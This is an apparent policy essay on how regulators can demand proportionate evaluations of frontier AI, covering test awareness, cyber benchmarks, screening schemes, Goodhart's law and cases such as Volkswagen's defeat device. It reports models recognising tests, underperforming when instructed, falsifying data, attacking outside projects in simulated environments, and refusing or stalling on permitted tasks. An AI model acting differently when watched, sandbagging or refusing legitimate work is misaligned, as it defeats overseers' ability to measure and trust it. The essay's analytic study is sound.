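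Spoken awareness of being tested has become much more common in the newest models. Apollo found it in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples at the high setting. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it was significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, though it had affected behaviour only modestly so far. Developers may struggle to train it away. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that his team removed every example with test awareness from an early stage of o3's safety training, but awareness still increased.

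### Capability tests and propensity tests

A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write one, even if it knew it was being tested. Test awareness only makes a failure harder to interpret, because the model might have failed on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A developer with a threshold of 75 per cent would have wrongly concluded that the models' ability was below it. The experiment shows that the models can underperform when told to, but not that they choose to on their own. OpenAI concluded, however, that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to underperform covertly.

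Testers have partial defences. They can train the model further on similar tasks, so that it gets into the habit of answering correctly, or compare the result with other evidence, as METR did. They can also look for signs of deliberate failure. Anthropic had another model look for refusals, deliberate errors or low effort in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Such a check works only if the signs are visible in the transcript.

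A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts a propensity test more than a capability test, because the tester wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognised none of 50 tests, it would have a 0.5 per cent chance of passing them all. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each test, its chance of passing them all would be about 8 per cent, and if it recognised every test, it would be certain to pass.

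Stronger elicitation can't fix this problem as it can in a capability test. If a tester pushes a model into breaking a rule, the tester learns that the model can be pushed, but not how often it would break the rule unprompted. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But because of Astra's high test awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo did not believe that low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

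Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI placed Astra in simulated cyber tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it believed nobody could be hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI couldn't yet tell whether that was the reason. It noted that in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of an environment simulated before taking such actions.

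Using tasks that more closely resemble real work can reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, with simulated tool responses, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each take the next turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. Astra showed test awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, far less than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes test awareness the models mentioned an unlikely explanation for the difference, though it doesn't rule out awareness they didn't mention.

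METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator therefore can't treat a falling rate of misbehaviour as proof of progress unless it also knows how the developer achieved the reduction.

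### What developers disclose

A regulator can judge elicitation only if the developer reports the test conditions. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' published documents with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. It marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "Not Mentioned". This doesn't prove that their testing was poor, because companies may have done work they didn't publish, and some of the models predate the Code. But an outsider couldn't have told whether a low score from these companies was reassuring.

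Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed more. Anthropic reported using tools, extended reasoning and helpful-only versions of its models in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI said it used helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but its system card for GPT-5 didn't specify which tests used which technique. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests, and OpenAI reported 12 in some of its own.

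Differences this large make scores incomparable. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 40 per cent chance of solving a task at least once in 10 independent attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 50. More helpfully, when AISI published its estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, it stated its limit of 2.5 million tokens and the length of its longest task, 12 hours. It also said that two of the newest models succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks even within that limit, so readers can see that the estimates for those models may be too low.

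## How much evaluation a regulator may demand

More attempts, longer runs and better tools make a model's failure more informative, but they require more of the developer's time and money. A European regulator can't demand them without limit, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to model evaluations, drawing on workshops that the AI Office held. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, which would have to justify any demand for more testing. They write in a personal capacity, so the article indicates how some officials think but doesn't commit the Commission.

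### Suitable, necessary and balanced

To be suitable, an evaluation must provide at least a minimum of information about the risk. The security quiz would fail this test. An evaluation is unnecessary if a less burdensome one is at least as informative, and the regulator should then ask for that one. Balancing weighs an evaluation's informational value against its burden, and the evaluation fails only if the burden clearly outweighs that value.

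The burden of an evaluation includes more than money. Mougan and colleagues also count intrusion on the developer's business, such as requiring access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupting a service people already use. They include the work of designing the test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. The European Commission's Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, so a developer that hopes to release a model next week would have to wait about a month. That delay may not weigh much in the developer's favor, since Mougan and colleagues want regulators to consider how far a developer's constraints are self-inflicted.

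The article illustrates the three tests with a graph of burden against effectiveness, its term for how well an evaluation informs the regulator. Each curve represents a method, such as a set of hacking tasks, and each point on the curve is one way of running that method, for example with 50 tasks or 500. Points below a minimum level of effectiveness are unsuitable. The best of the remaining points form a Pareto frontier, along which the regulator can't get more information without imposing more burden. An evaluation is necessary if it lies on this frontier, and balancing means choosing a point on it.

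Here is an invented example with a minimum effectiveness of 30 out of 100.

| Invented evaluation | Burden | Effectiveness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security quiz | €1,000 | 5 | Unsuitable |
| 20 flaws with hints | €10,000 | 40 | On the frontier |
| 20 flaws without hints, in a test the developer builds itself | €60,000 | 55 | Unnecessary, because the next test is cheaper and better |
| 50 flaws without hints, in an existing public test | €50,000 | 70 | On the frontier |
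| Attack on a simulated hospital network | €400,000 | 75 | On the frontier |

"Necessary" therefore has a weaker meaning here than in everyday speech. Three of these evaluations are necessary, each for the level of effectiveness it reaches, and the regulator still has to choose between them. The simulated network scores five points more than the public test and costs €350,000 more. That might be reasonable for a powerful model that anyone can download, but not for a small update to a weak one. The regulator may also doubt that 75 is better than 70, and if it treats the two as equal, the simulated network is no longer necessary. Mougan and colleagues accept that someone has to make a value judgement about which differences matter.

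### Three cyber tests compared

Mougan and colleagues conclude that HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym each have versions on the frontier. Vasilios Mavroudis co-wrote both their article and HonestCyberEval.

The tests differ most in how much help the model gets. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested models on a copy of the web server Nginx with 14 planted flaws, taken from an AI security competition. It gave each model the files that contained a flaw, named the kind of error to trigger, and allowed up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggered it. Failure with this much help is reassuring, but success is weak evidence of danger, because the input only has to cause an error that monitoring software detects, not give an intruder control of the server.

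CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). In the main task, the model gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, with details such as its approximate location, and has to write an input that triggers it. Mougan and colleagues call CyberGym highly realistic for end-to-end discovery and exploitation, which seems too generous. A model that starts with a description of the flaw hasn't discovered it, and Wang and colleagues list exploitation as future work. Several of the same researchers have since built a broader test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), arguing that existing evaluations don't capture the whole process from finding a flaw to repairing it.

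CyberGym has a harder setting without descriptions of the flaws, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered only 3.5 per cent of the target flaws. Wang and colleagues also used this setting to search the latest versions of 431 projects, and confirmed that GPT-5 had found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 had found 7. GPT-5 is also better at the main task, so the main score may be a fair guide to how well a model discovers flaws, although comparing only two models gives weak evidence.

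*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closest to the hospital scenario. It uses 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. In the Detect task, the model gets the code, access to a running copy of the system and any logins it needs, and has to find a flaw and write a working exploit. In the Exploit task, it also gets the details of a particular flaw, and in the Patch task it has to repair one. A regulator can therefore see which step a model fails at. The best agents exploited 67.5 per cent of flaws when given the details but found only 12.5 per cent on their own.

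| Test | What the model gets | Best score in the paper | Reported running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The files with the flaw and the type of error | 13 of 14 | Up to $327 per model |
| BountyBench, Detect | Code, a running system, logins | 12.5% | $44 to $368 per agent |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The same, with details of one flaw | 67.5% | $5 to $196 per agent |
| CyberGym, main task | Code and a description of the flaw | 22.0% | About $3,000 per full run |

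Models sometimes fail tasks in the two harder tests for reasons other than inability. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1 per cent of the time when it ran inside the company's programming agent. In CyberGym, o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and solved under 3 per cent of the tasks.

The running costs are tiny for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, takes in $3,000 about every three minutes. Building the tests is more of a burden. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a system or task to BountyBench takes up to tens of hours of manual work. But researchers have published the result, so a developer doesn't have to repeat that work. Some developers already report CyberGym scores in their system cards, so requiring that score would add very little to their costs.

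Running costs also depend on the model. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, a full run of ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's code engine, cost about $36,428 with Claude Mythos Preview and $3,075 with GPT-5.5. The same test can therefore cost one developer more than ten times as much as it costs another.

A developer can also run a smaller version of a test. CyberGym has a random subset of 300 flaws that should cost about $600 to run. If a model succeeds half the time, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points on the full set and 5.7 on the subset. If the release decision depends on whether the model scores above 20 per cent, and it scores 50 per cent on the subset, the full run is very unlikely to change the decision. The regulator would then struggle to justify the other $2,400 as necessary.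 HonestCyberEval's 14 flaws would give a margin of about 26 points, which is too wide for tracking progress but may be enough to show that a model is very poor at the task.

### What newer models do to the ranking

HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests, was out of date before the article appeared in February 2026. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, had already solved 13 of its 14 tasks, and models have improved greatly since then. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Today's leading models would almost certainly pass HonestCyberEval, so it can no longer distinguish between them. It might still help with a much weaker model, but for a frontier model it probably falls below the minimum for suitability.

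BountyBench and CyberGym left more room for improvement, but their published scores date from 2025, and current models have probably used up much of that room. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a harder test, Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of 41 flaws, with occasional human hints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra has since saturated ExploitBench, although its score may be inflated.

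The ranking by running cost probably still holds, because CyberGym has far more tasks than the other two benchmarks. The ranking by how informative they are is much less certain. For a current model, BountyBench's Detect task or CyberGym's setting without descriptions may be the most informative, because both withhold the help that made the other tasks easier. Zhang and colleagues expected this and designed BountyBench so that testers could give stronger models less information.

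Testers can build harder evaluations, but this takes time. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, spent six months on FrontierCyber. In this evaluation, models attack real phones, databases and networks that have their normal defences in place and no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels, and neither model solved an "elite" challenge.

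FrontierCyber can therefore still separate strong models, but its results are harder to interpret. Nobody knows in advance how difficult an unsolved target is, so Irregular must estimate. Astra scored better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that some estimates were wrong. Dan Lahav, another co-author of the proportionality article, declares a financial interest in Irregular.

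### Screening before full testing

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with a cheap test. How much a regulator gains from this depends on the test's cost and how often it flags dangerous and safe models. Suppose a screening test costs 10 units, a full evaluation costs 200, and, as before, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Assume the full evaluation catches every dangerous model it is used on. The table compares the three tests from the earlier example as screens, along with an even easier task that flags 99 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of safe ones.

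| Screening test | Models that need the full evaluation | Average cost per model | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Demanding | 450 | 100 | 10 |
| Easier task | 639 | 138 | 1 |
| Lax | 75 | 25 | 70 |
| Saturated | 950 | 200 | 5 |

The demanding test sends 45 per cent of models on to the full evaluation and halves the average cost, but it clears one in ten dangerous models. The lax test is by far the cheapest, so a regulator that considered only burden would choose it and clear most of the dangerous models. A saturated screen is worse than no screen because it flags so many models that it saves nothing, and the few it clears include dangerous ones by chance. A regulator that used HonestCyberEval to screen today's strongest models would risk this result.

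Whether halving the cost justifies clearing ten dangerous models depends on the damage they might do. The demanding screen saves 100,000 units, or 10,000 for each dangerous model it clears. If a full evaluation costs €1 million, the saving is €50 million per dangerous model. If each dangerous model had a one in ten chance of causing €1 billion in damage, the expected loss would be €100 million per model, twice the saving. The easier task would be a much better choice because it clears only one dangerous model and saves about 62,000 units, or about €311 million. This supports the recommendation to start with an easy task, provided some models still fail it.

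Whether a screen is acceptable also depends on the share of new models that are dangerous. If half were dangerous, 14 per cent of the models that the demanding screen cleared would be dangerous, which is above the regulator's 5 per cent limit. A screen that is acceptable this year may therefore become unacceptable as models grow more capable and more of them are dangerous, even if its alarm rates stay the same.

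### The Code's lighter tests and exemption

Under the European Commission's Code, signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, including during training, and the results can lead them to test more broadly or deeply. They run these evaluations at points they have justified in advance, such as after a certain amount of training computation or before more people get access. Mougan and colleagues cite this as consistent with their approach, but a developer whose model does well on a light test must still complete the full assessment before release. In the invented example, the developer would spend 10 units several times and then 200 as well, so the light tests would give it an earlier warning of danger but wouldn't save it anything.

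A developer can save some effort in the full assessment by reusing earlier work that is still appropriate. One of the Code's recitals also allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The demanding screen would hardly meet that standard, because 1.8 per cent of the models it clears are dangerous.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is more generous. The developer may skip independent external testing before release and needn't give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, though it must still run its own evaluations. It must compare the new model with a reference model that it knows well and whose risks it has no reasonable grounds to think unacceptable. The reference model must also have either completed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The second option allows a reference model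 that never had a full assessment, but this probably matters little in practice, since a new model no more capable than one from early 2025 would be far behind the leading models.

Gradual drift could be a bigger problem. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and a model that has completed the process can become the reference for the next one. Suppose ten successive models each score two points higher than the one before. The tenth would be 20 points above the original reference, and outside evaluators might not have tested any of the ten. An official could object, because the Code requires a safety margin and the exemption doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased. But the official would have to compare the tenth model with the original reference as well as the ninth.

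Vanschoren's external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which doesn't represent the Commission's position, proposes a tiered scheme for a different decision, namely which general-purpose models should count as having systemic risk. It suggests two triggers, advanced general capabilities and harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal. Every general-purpose model would first take an inexpensive set of capability tests, with some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a threshold and showed no warning signs would usually need no further testing. The rest, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would go on to targeted tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

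This scheme would save developers of weaker models a lot of work, but it could miss some of the less capable but still dangerous models that Vanschoren warns about. A modest model that was unusually good at finding software flaws might fall below the general threshold, show no sign of manipulation or loss of control, and so never be given the cyber test. Adding short cyber and biology tests to the first stage would narrow this gap with little extra work.

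### When almost every test is "necessary"

The necessity test works best if effectiveness is a single number, as in the invented table, but real evaluations differ in several respects. CyberGym contains many more software flaws than BountyBench, but they are all memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. BountyBench includes other kinds. One of its flaws let a user of the Lunary platform delete another user's project, because the program didn't check who was asking. A similar flaw in a hospital's record system might let one patient open another's file, and a model's CyberGym score would be poor evidence of whether it could find that flaw.

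The more aspects of effectiveness a regulator counts, the fewer tests it can rule out. Suppose the burden and effectiveness of ten tests vary randomly and independently. If effectiveness is a single score, on average about three of the ten will have no rival that is both less burdensome and more effective. If it consists of four independent scores, for realism, sensitivity, specificity and rigour, about eight will have no rival that is less burdensome and better on all four. The regulator could then call almost any of the tests necessary. Real scores are unlikely to be this independent, since a carefully built test may be strong in several respects, so the regulator could rule out more tests. Even so, most of the hard choices would be left to the balancing stage, where the principle gives the least guidance.

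A regulator can limit this problem by comparing tests for one scenario and one decision. If the question is whether a gang could break into a hospital's record system, a test's coverage of video software matters little, even if it improves the overall score. Mougan and colleagues also ask researchers to document how burdensome and effective their evaluations are relative to others, which would at least give officials something to compare.

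### Small developers, precaution and the courts

Mougan and colleagues want regulators to weigh the burden of an evaluation against the developer's size and capacity. A €500,000 evaluation would cost 5 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €10 million, but only 0.005 per cent for one with €10 billion. The Code lets smaller companies include less detail in their reports where their size requires it, and lets them ask the AI Office for support with external testing.

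However, the danger depends on the model rather than on the company's revenue. If a small company and a large one both release models that can exploit the same 20 flaws, a hospital faces much the same threat from each. The small company's model may even be more dangerous if anyone can download it, or if the company has too few staff to watch for misuse. There is still a case for easing the burden on small companies, because a law that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. But a regulator could make testing cheaper instead of requiring less of it. Vanschoren suggests shared testing infrastructure and open-source benchmarks, which would help small developers while keeping the regulator as well informed.

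The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, can justify more testing than a regulator's best estimate of the risk would suggest. Suppose an official estimates that each of two models has a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. The estimate for the first is based on a dozen good tests, and the estimate for the second on little more than a description of the training data. The official has more reason to test the second model further, because its true risk could be much higher. Mougan and colleagues allow for this by asking regulators to consider how confident they are in an estimate. They argue that continuing to test until confidence is adequate should carry considerable weight in the balancing stage.

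This reconciles the two principles in theory, but the article doesn't define adequate confidence. After ten clean results, a developer can object that an eleventh test is excessive, and a cautious official can reply that the science remains uncertain. A limit set in advance would help. For example, the regulator could agree to stop requiring tests once the estimated risk is below 5 per cent under every reasonable assumption about the test's alarm rates.

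Courts are unlikely to settle such disputes in detail. Mougan and colleagues cite a 1991 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission "must have a power of appraisal" when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations, along with similar later cases. A developer that challenged a demand for testing would probably lose if the AI Office had reasoned carefully and chosen a test only slightly more expensive than an equally good one. It would have a better chance against a demand for the security quiz, or for a test that cost ten times as much as an equally good one. This discretion lets officials act on uncertain evidence, but developers can't use the graph to predict exactly what they will have to do.

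### When the test itself causes harm

Realistic cyber tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them. In 2026, cyber evaluations by several AI developers reached the systems of real organisations. Mougan and colleagues' account of burden includes the developer's expenses and any disruption to its business or users, but not damage to a hospital or software company that never agreed to take part.

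That damage could easily exceed the cost of running the test. Suppose a test costs €40,000 to run and has a 1 in 500 chance of escaping and causing €50 million in damage. The expected damage is €100,000, two and a half times the running cost. A regulator that ignored this expected damage might demand a test whose total cost outweighs its benefit. The precautionary principle would then be a reason to test less, or at least differently.

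Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, so simulating the internet is often better. AISI did this in its experiment with Astra, so the model's attacks on outside software projects hurt nobody. If a tester had left real access on by mistake and Astra had still attacked in 12 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one attack on a real project in ten independent runs would have been about 72 per cent.

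Even a contained test can produce dangerous information. When Wang and colleagues ran CyberGym, the models found previously unknown flaws in software in use. The researchers told the software's maintainers and withheld the details until a repair was available or 90 days had passed. A regulator that requires such tests should also require a plan for handling what they uncover, because a leaked list of working attacks could help the criminals the law is meant to stop.

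Counting harm to outsiders can change which test is necessary. A test on a simulated network that is as informative as one on live systems, but can't damage a real hospital, imposes less burden overall even if it costs the developer more. Screening also reduces the risk to outsiders, because fewer models go through the riskiest stage. In the invented example, the demanding screen would cut the number of full evaluations, each of which could go wrong, from 1,000 to 450.

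## How the wording of a requirement shapes what gets tested

Once officials have found a test that is informative enough and not too burdensome, a rule can name that test, set a quality standard for whatever test the developer uses, or require the developer to write and follow its own plan. The wording affects what officials can enforce and how a developer could comply without revealing the risk.

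| Form of requirement | The cyberattack law might say | What an official checks | How the risk could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | "Run CyberGym and publish the score" | Whether the developer ran it, and the score | The test is outdated or too narrow, or the developer has adapted its model to it |
| Standard of quality | "Evaluate cyber capabilities with state-of-the-art methods" | Whether the methods were good enough | The developer picks the gentlest method it can defend |
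| Own plan | "Publish a plan for assessing cyber risk, and follow it" | Whether the developer kept its promises | The developer promises little |

The third form is a kind of management-based regulation, a term Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use in *Management-Based Regulation* for rules that make companies plan towards a public goal but let them decide how to reach it. They contrast it with technology standards, which prescribe equipment or steps, and performance standards, which limit the harm itself. A requirement to run a named test is close to a technology standard. A true performance standard would be hard to write for catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can measure in advance how many disasters a model will cause.

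### Naming the test

An official needs little expertise to enforce a requirement that names a test, such as CyberGym, because they only have to check whether the developer ran it and what the model scored. But a developer that knows which test counts can get a better result without making its model any safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

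This can happen even when every developer reports its score honestly. Suppose a law delays every model flagged by the demanding test from the earlier example, which caught 90 per cent of dangerous models and 40 per cent of safe ones. Each developer trains several versions of its model and releases one that passes. Some versions pass because they can't write exploits, and others only because they perform badly in that test's format. If this selection halved the rates at which the test flags dangerous and safe models, the share of dangerous models among those that passed would rise from 1.8 to 7.1 per cent, above the regulator's 5 per cent limit.

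Naming a specific test in a law also encourages companies to do only what the law requires. A developer with ten evaluators and a legal deadline will probably assign them to the required cyber test before it looks into risks the law doesn't cover. The test score may still be accurate, but the regulator learns nothing from it about those other risks.

Volkswagen went much further than either of these. Regulators certified diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. In spring 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In May 2014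 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. When the US government made the case public in September 2015, the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Volkswagen broke the letter of the law, because US and European rules banned such "defeat devices". But the fixed schedule made the test easy to recognise, and an official who saw only laboratory results had no reason to suspect cheating. An AI model may recognise a familiar test even if no engineer has programmed it to.

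Since September 2017, the EU has also required new types of car to pass a test on public roads. A car fitted with portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. Because the traffic and route vary, software can't just match a known schedule. But the EU at first let new types emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement error, and the test still applies only within set ranges of temperature and altitude, which a manufacturer can design for.

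A law on AI could specify a procedure for making the test rather than a fixed set of tasks. For example, it could require that shortly before each evaluation, a laboratory randomly select 50 flaws discovered in the past three months to use in the test. The developer would know what kind of task to expect, but not the specific tasks.

### A stress test that nobody updated

A regulator can also choose a good test and then let it become outdated. The companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee US home loans. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) and required it to check every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of severe financial stress. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test. When the test came into use in 2002, experts called it "state of the art", and prominent economists concluded that a company that met the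 standard had almost no risk of insolvency.

Both companies passed in all 24 quarters until June 2008. In September 2008 the government took control of them because they were insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model of defaults from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it or added variables such as borrowers' credit scores. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times the number the model predicted.

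Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter with the data available at the time. With these updates and extra variables, the model would have shown a shortage of capital a year earlier than the original did. If OFHEO had also assumed that house prices would fall by 18 per cent, as they really did, instead of 11, the shortage would have been apparent at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for assuming a milder fall, since hardly anyone expected the real one. They are more critical of its assumption that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default.

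The test also covered only loans that the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so earlier tests missed many of the worst loans. A model evaluation has a similar gap if it covers the current version but not the tools the developer plans to add next month.

The wording of the 1992 law helps explain why OFHEO changed the test so little. The test had to be specific enough for anyone with the data to run it, and OFHEO had to consult the public before changing the rule. OFHEO published every equation so that the companies could work out their capital requirements in advance. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies had less reason to invest in their own risk management, and could take risks that the model didn't capture. Another reason OFHEO changed the test so little was that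 both companies had powerful friends in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget.

The Federal Reserve's stress tests for large banks, introduced after the crisis, corrected part of the design. The Fed runs them every year and changes the scenario each time, so a bank can't prepare for one fixed recession.

### Benchmarks age faster than laws

An AI benchmark can become useless in little more than a year, whereas a mortgage model from the 1990s took about a decade to become dangerously wrong. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time scored about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

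The two scores come from different versions. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, and the best model at launch had got all its points on the other 29, it would have solved only about 9 per cent of those 29.

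Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duty to evaluate the most capable models took effect in August 2025. If the proposal had named MMLU, which was then a hard test on which GPT-3 had scored about 44 per cent, the law would have required developers to start with a test that the best models had nearly solved.

Benchmark designers can delay this by writing harder questions. El Filali and Bedar recommend making a new benchmark hard enough that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. They also describe stricter advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero. Harder questions keep a benchmark useful for longer, but a regulator that wants to clear weak models still needs an easy test.

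### A hiring law that most employers met with silence

A named test can also be too narrow from the start. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law prescribes the calculation, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio" (AI Audits USA, *Local Law 144 statistics*). Auditors conventionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning.

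If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75, which is a warning sign. If it selects 36 women, the ratio is 0.90. A tool with that ratio could still reject almost everyone over 55, and the required test wouldn't show it because the law doesn't require a comparison by age. A tool that chose people at random would also have ratios close to 1, although it would be useless for finding good employees. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

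The prescribed formula makes compliance easier. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to automate the required tests, and list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems they met. The formula still leaves some choice about which data to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the omission.

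The larger problem was finding out who had to comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. The rest may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. SHRM's *New York City AI law* reports that the city narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting and left employers wide discretion. The city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. An employer can post nothing and say that its recruiters give the interview at least as much weight as the score, and an outsider can't tell that employer from one that is breaking the law.

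The New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in a sample of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, AI Audits USA reports. A Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

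A simple change of wording would also help. If the law required every large employer to state either that it uses a covered tool or why it doesn't, an employer that said nothing would be breaking the law. The AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable models to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold.

### "At least state of the art"

A rule that sets a quality standard can keep up with new tests without being amended. The Code of Practice requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for model evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation, elicitation and tests of safeguards. The European Commission's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

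This definition prevents two kinds of decline. A developer can't keep using a test only because it was good when the Code appeared, so HonestCyberEval, which a model from 2024 nearly solved, would hardly qualify for today's strongest models. Developers also can't lower the standard together. If they all ran security quizzes, that would be common practice, but better published tests would still define the forefront.

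The definition leaves room for dispute. Suppose a developer finishes its cyber evaluation on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 April. On 15 March, a university publishes an elicitation method that raises similar models' scores on a 50-flaw test from 20 to 30. The Code doesn't specify whether the developer has to repeat the evaluation. A company could also have a better method that it has never published. Officials would then be judging other developers, and perhaps the company itself, against a forefront they can't see. One recital encourages signatories to share evaluation methods but doesn't require it.

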